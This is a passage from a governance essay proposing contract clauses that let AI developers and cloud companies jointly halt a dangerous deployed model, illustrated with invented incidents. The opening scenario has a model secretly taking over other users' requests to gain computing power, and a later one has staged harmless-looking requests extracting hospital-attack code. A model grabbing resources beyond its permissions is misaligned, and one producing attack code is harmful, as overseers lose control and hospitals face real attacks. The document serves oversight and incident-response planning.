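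Another of their invented cases shows why the division matters. At night, a model with internet access starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. An automatic limit cuts off most customers, and by 5 a.m. the security team concludes that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team's leader consults the company's plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone. The model itself turns out to have taken over other users' requests to get more computing power. The plan works because the developer controls every copy. If a cloud company also ran one, the team's leader would have to persuade a stranger there to turn it off too.

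Developers have since used many of these tools, whether or not they took them from the proposal. Examples include the filter on Fable 5, the approved list for Mythos 5, and Control Room for OpenAI's own research jobs. Partnership on AI also advises developers to notify partners of significant incidents.

There is no public sign that any developer has adopted the advice on partners that hold model weights. Perez finds that no leading developer's safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running. This is slightly overstated, because OpenAI has an emergency procedure, although it doesn't mention partners' copies. The secret contracts between developers and partners may go further than the public frameworks.

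### Ten clauses for a written agreement

The table sets out terms that a developer and a cloud company could adopt for a powerful model. The time limits are suggestions, and the companies could run a drill to check whether they can meet them.

| Subject | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Scope of release | Both companies approve each model for a stated platform and group of users. A trial on members of the public counts as a release. A significant update needs a new approval. |
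| Decision-makers | Each company names one person and two deputies. If one does not answer within 10 minutes, the next decides. |
| Evidence for a stop | A credible report justifies a restriction for up to 24 hours. A dangerous result that either company has reproduced justifies a suspension. |
| Time limits | The cloud company stops the base model within one hour of an order and customised copies within four. One company alone can suspend a model for 72 hours at most. |
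| Disagreement | An assessor whom both companies chose in advance decides within 48 hours. Until then, the model stays off if the fault could kill people or disable essential services. Otherwise it returns with restrictions when the 72 hours end. |
| Customised copies | The cloud company keeps a list that links every customised copy to its base model. An order to stop the base model covers them all. |
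| Logs | Both companies keep the weights, settings and traffic records for the 30 days before a stop until the investigation ends. Named investigators from the developer may see the suspicious exchanges. |
| Resumption | Each company tests the repair separately, and both approve the return. Customised copies need their own tests. |
| Cost | The companies share the cloud company's lost profit equally. A company that orders a stop in bad faith pays all of it. |
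| Drills | The companies practise twice a year, once at a weekend without warning. |

The first clause depends on the meaning of "significant". Partnership on AI suggests asking whether an update drastically extends what the model can do or creates new risks. Its examples are adding video to a text model and connecting it to live databases. These examples would work better in a contract than the general test, because two companies can hardly disagree about whether a model has gained access to a database. In doubtful cases, the update should wait for approval.

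Naming individuals is useful, even if it may look bureaucratic, because shared responsibility often means that nobody acts. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator. Everyone there had the authority to stop the escalator, but nobody had the job of doing it. People passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he later died.

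A cloud company would probably resist the clause on evidence most, because it must obey before it can argue, perhaps over a fault it has not seen for itself. But if its engineers could examine the evidence first, the model would keep running while they did, and a cautious engineer can always ask for one more test. In return, the cloud company gets the 72-hour limit, equal treatment and the rule on bad faith.

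Sharing the cost equally is a compromise, because a cloud company that bore the whole loss would have a strong reason to doubt every warning, while a developer that bore it might hesitate to give one. Bad faith is hard to prove, so the companies should define it narrowly, for example as a company ordering a stop on evidence it knew to be false. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest a mutual fund, like those shipowners use to pool large losses, from which a company could recover part of the cost of a stop.

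As drug companies do, the developer and its partner could put these terms in a document separate from their main contract. They could then show it to customers and regulators without revealing prices. But the main contract must refer to this document and specify which of the two prevails if they conflict, because an entire-agreement clause might otherwise cancel it. A military customer would need different terms, since a sudden shutdown during an operation could get people killed.

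### One weekend under the agreement

The following incident is invented. A developer has sold a model for a month, both on its own service and through a cloud company that runs a copy in 12 regions. An accounting company has trained a customised copy on the cloud company's service. The developer and the cloud company have signed the ten clauses above and the rule of equal treatment.

- Friday, 6:00 p.m.: A security researcher sends the developer a transcript in which a series of harmless-looking requests produces working code for attacks on hospital networks.
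- 6:40 p.m.: The developer's engineer on duty gets the same result, which is enough for a suspension. She calls the head of safety, who is on a flight.
- 6:50 p.m.: The first deputy takes over, reads the transcript and orders a stop.
- 7:05 p.m.: The developer shuts down its own service and calls the cloud company's emergency line. The manager on duty there suspects that the researcher has exaggerated, but he carries out the order.
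- 7:50 p.m.: The model is off in 11 regions. In the twelfth, test requests still get answers through a second entry point that the engineers had forgotten.
- 8:20 p.m.: The engineers close the second entry point, 15 minutes after the deadline.
- 9:00 p.m.: A hospital group that uses the model to summarise patients' notes finishes switching to an older one, as it had arranged with the cloud company.
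- 11:00 p.m.: The last of 212 customised copies goes off. The accounting company's customers have to sort their invoices by hand.
- Saturday, 9:00 a.m.: The cloud company searches its logs and finds three customers who sent the same series of requests. It blocks them and shows the exchanges to the developer's investigators.
- Sunday, 10:00 a.m.: The developer has a new filter that blocks 198 of its 200 test attacks. The cloud company tries 200 attacks of its own, and the filter blocks only 163. The cloud company refuses to resume.
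- Sunday, 8:00 p.m.: An improved filter blocks at least 198 attacks in both sets. The cloud company wants to reopen before Monday morning, but the developer wants another week of tests. They call the assessor.
- Monday, 2:00 p.m.: The assessor lets the base model return with requests about network software blocked. Customised copies stay off until the cloud company has tested them.

The cloud company's base model was off 75 minutes after the call. If the manager on duty had waited for his superiors until 10 a.m. on Monday, it would have run for another 63 hours. Separate testing was also useful on Sunday, because a filter that had passed the developer's own tests missed almost a fifth of the cloud company's attacks.

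If the cloud company earns $20,000 an hour in profit from the base model, the 66-hour stop cost it about $1.3 million, and the developer has to pay half of that. If the attack code had turned out not to work, and both companies had agreed on this by 8 a.m. on Saturday, the false alarm would have cost about $240,000. That seems acceptable once or twice a year, but not every week.

Three customers had the attack code before anybody raised the alarm, and no suspension could take it back. The companies could only warn the hospitals and the police. The agreement should have an eleventh clause specifying who gives those warnings, because the existing ten do not.

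The assessor is another weak point. The companies need one who understands the model, has no stake in either business and can be reached on a Sunday evening, and few organisations meet all three conditions. If the assessor had missed the 48-hour deadline, the model would have stayed off, because the fault threatened hospitals. If the fault had been less serious, a missed deadline would have allowed the cloud company to reopen with restrictions on Monday evening.

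Suppose a second cloud company runs a copy under an older contract without a stop clause. It asks for the evidence on Friday evening, has its own staff examine it, and turns the model off at noon on Saturday. For almost 17 hours, anyone who lost access to the first cloud can send the same requests to the second, and some customers' programs switch automatically. To prevent this, the developer has to get the same terms from every company that holds the weights before it delivers the next model, while it can still withhold that model.
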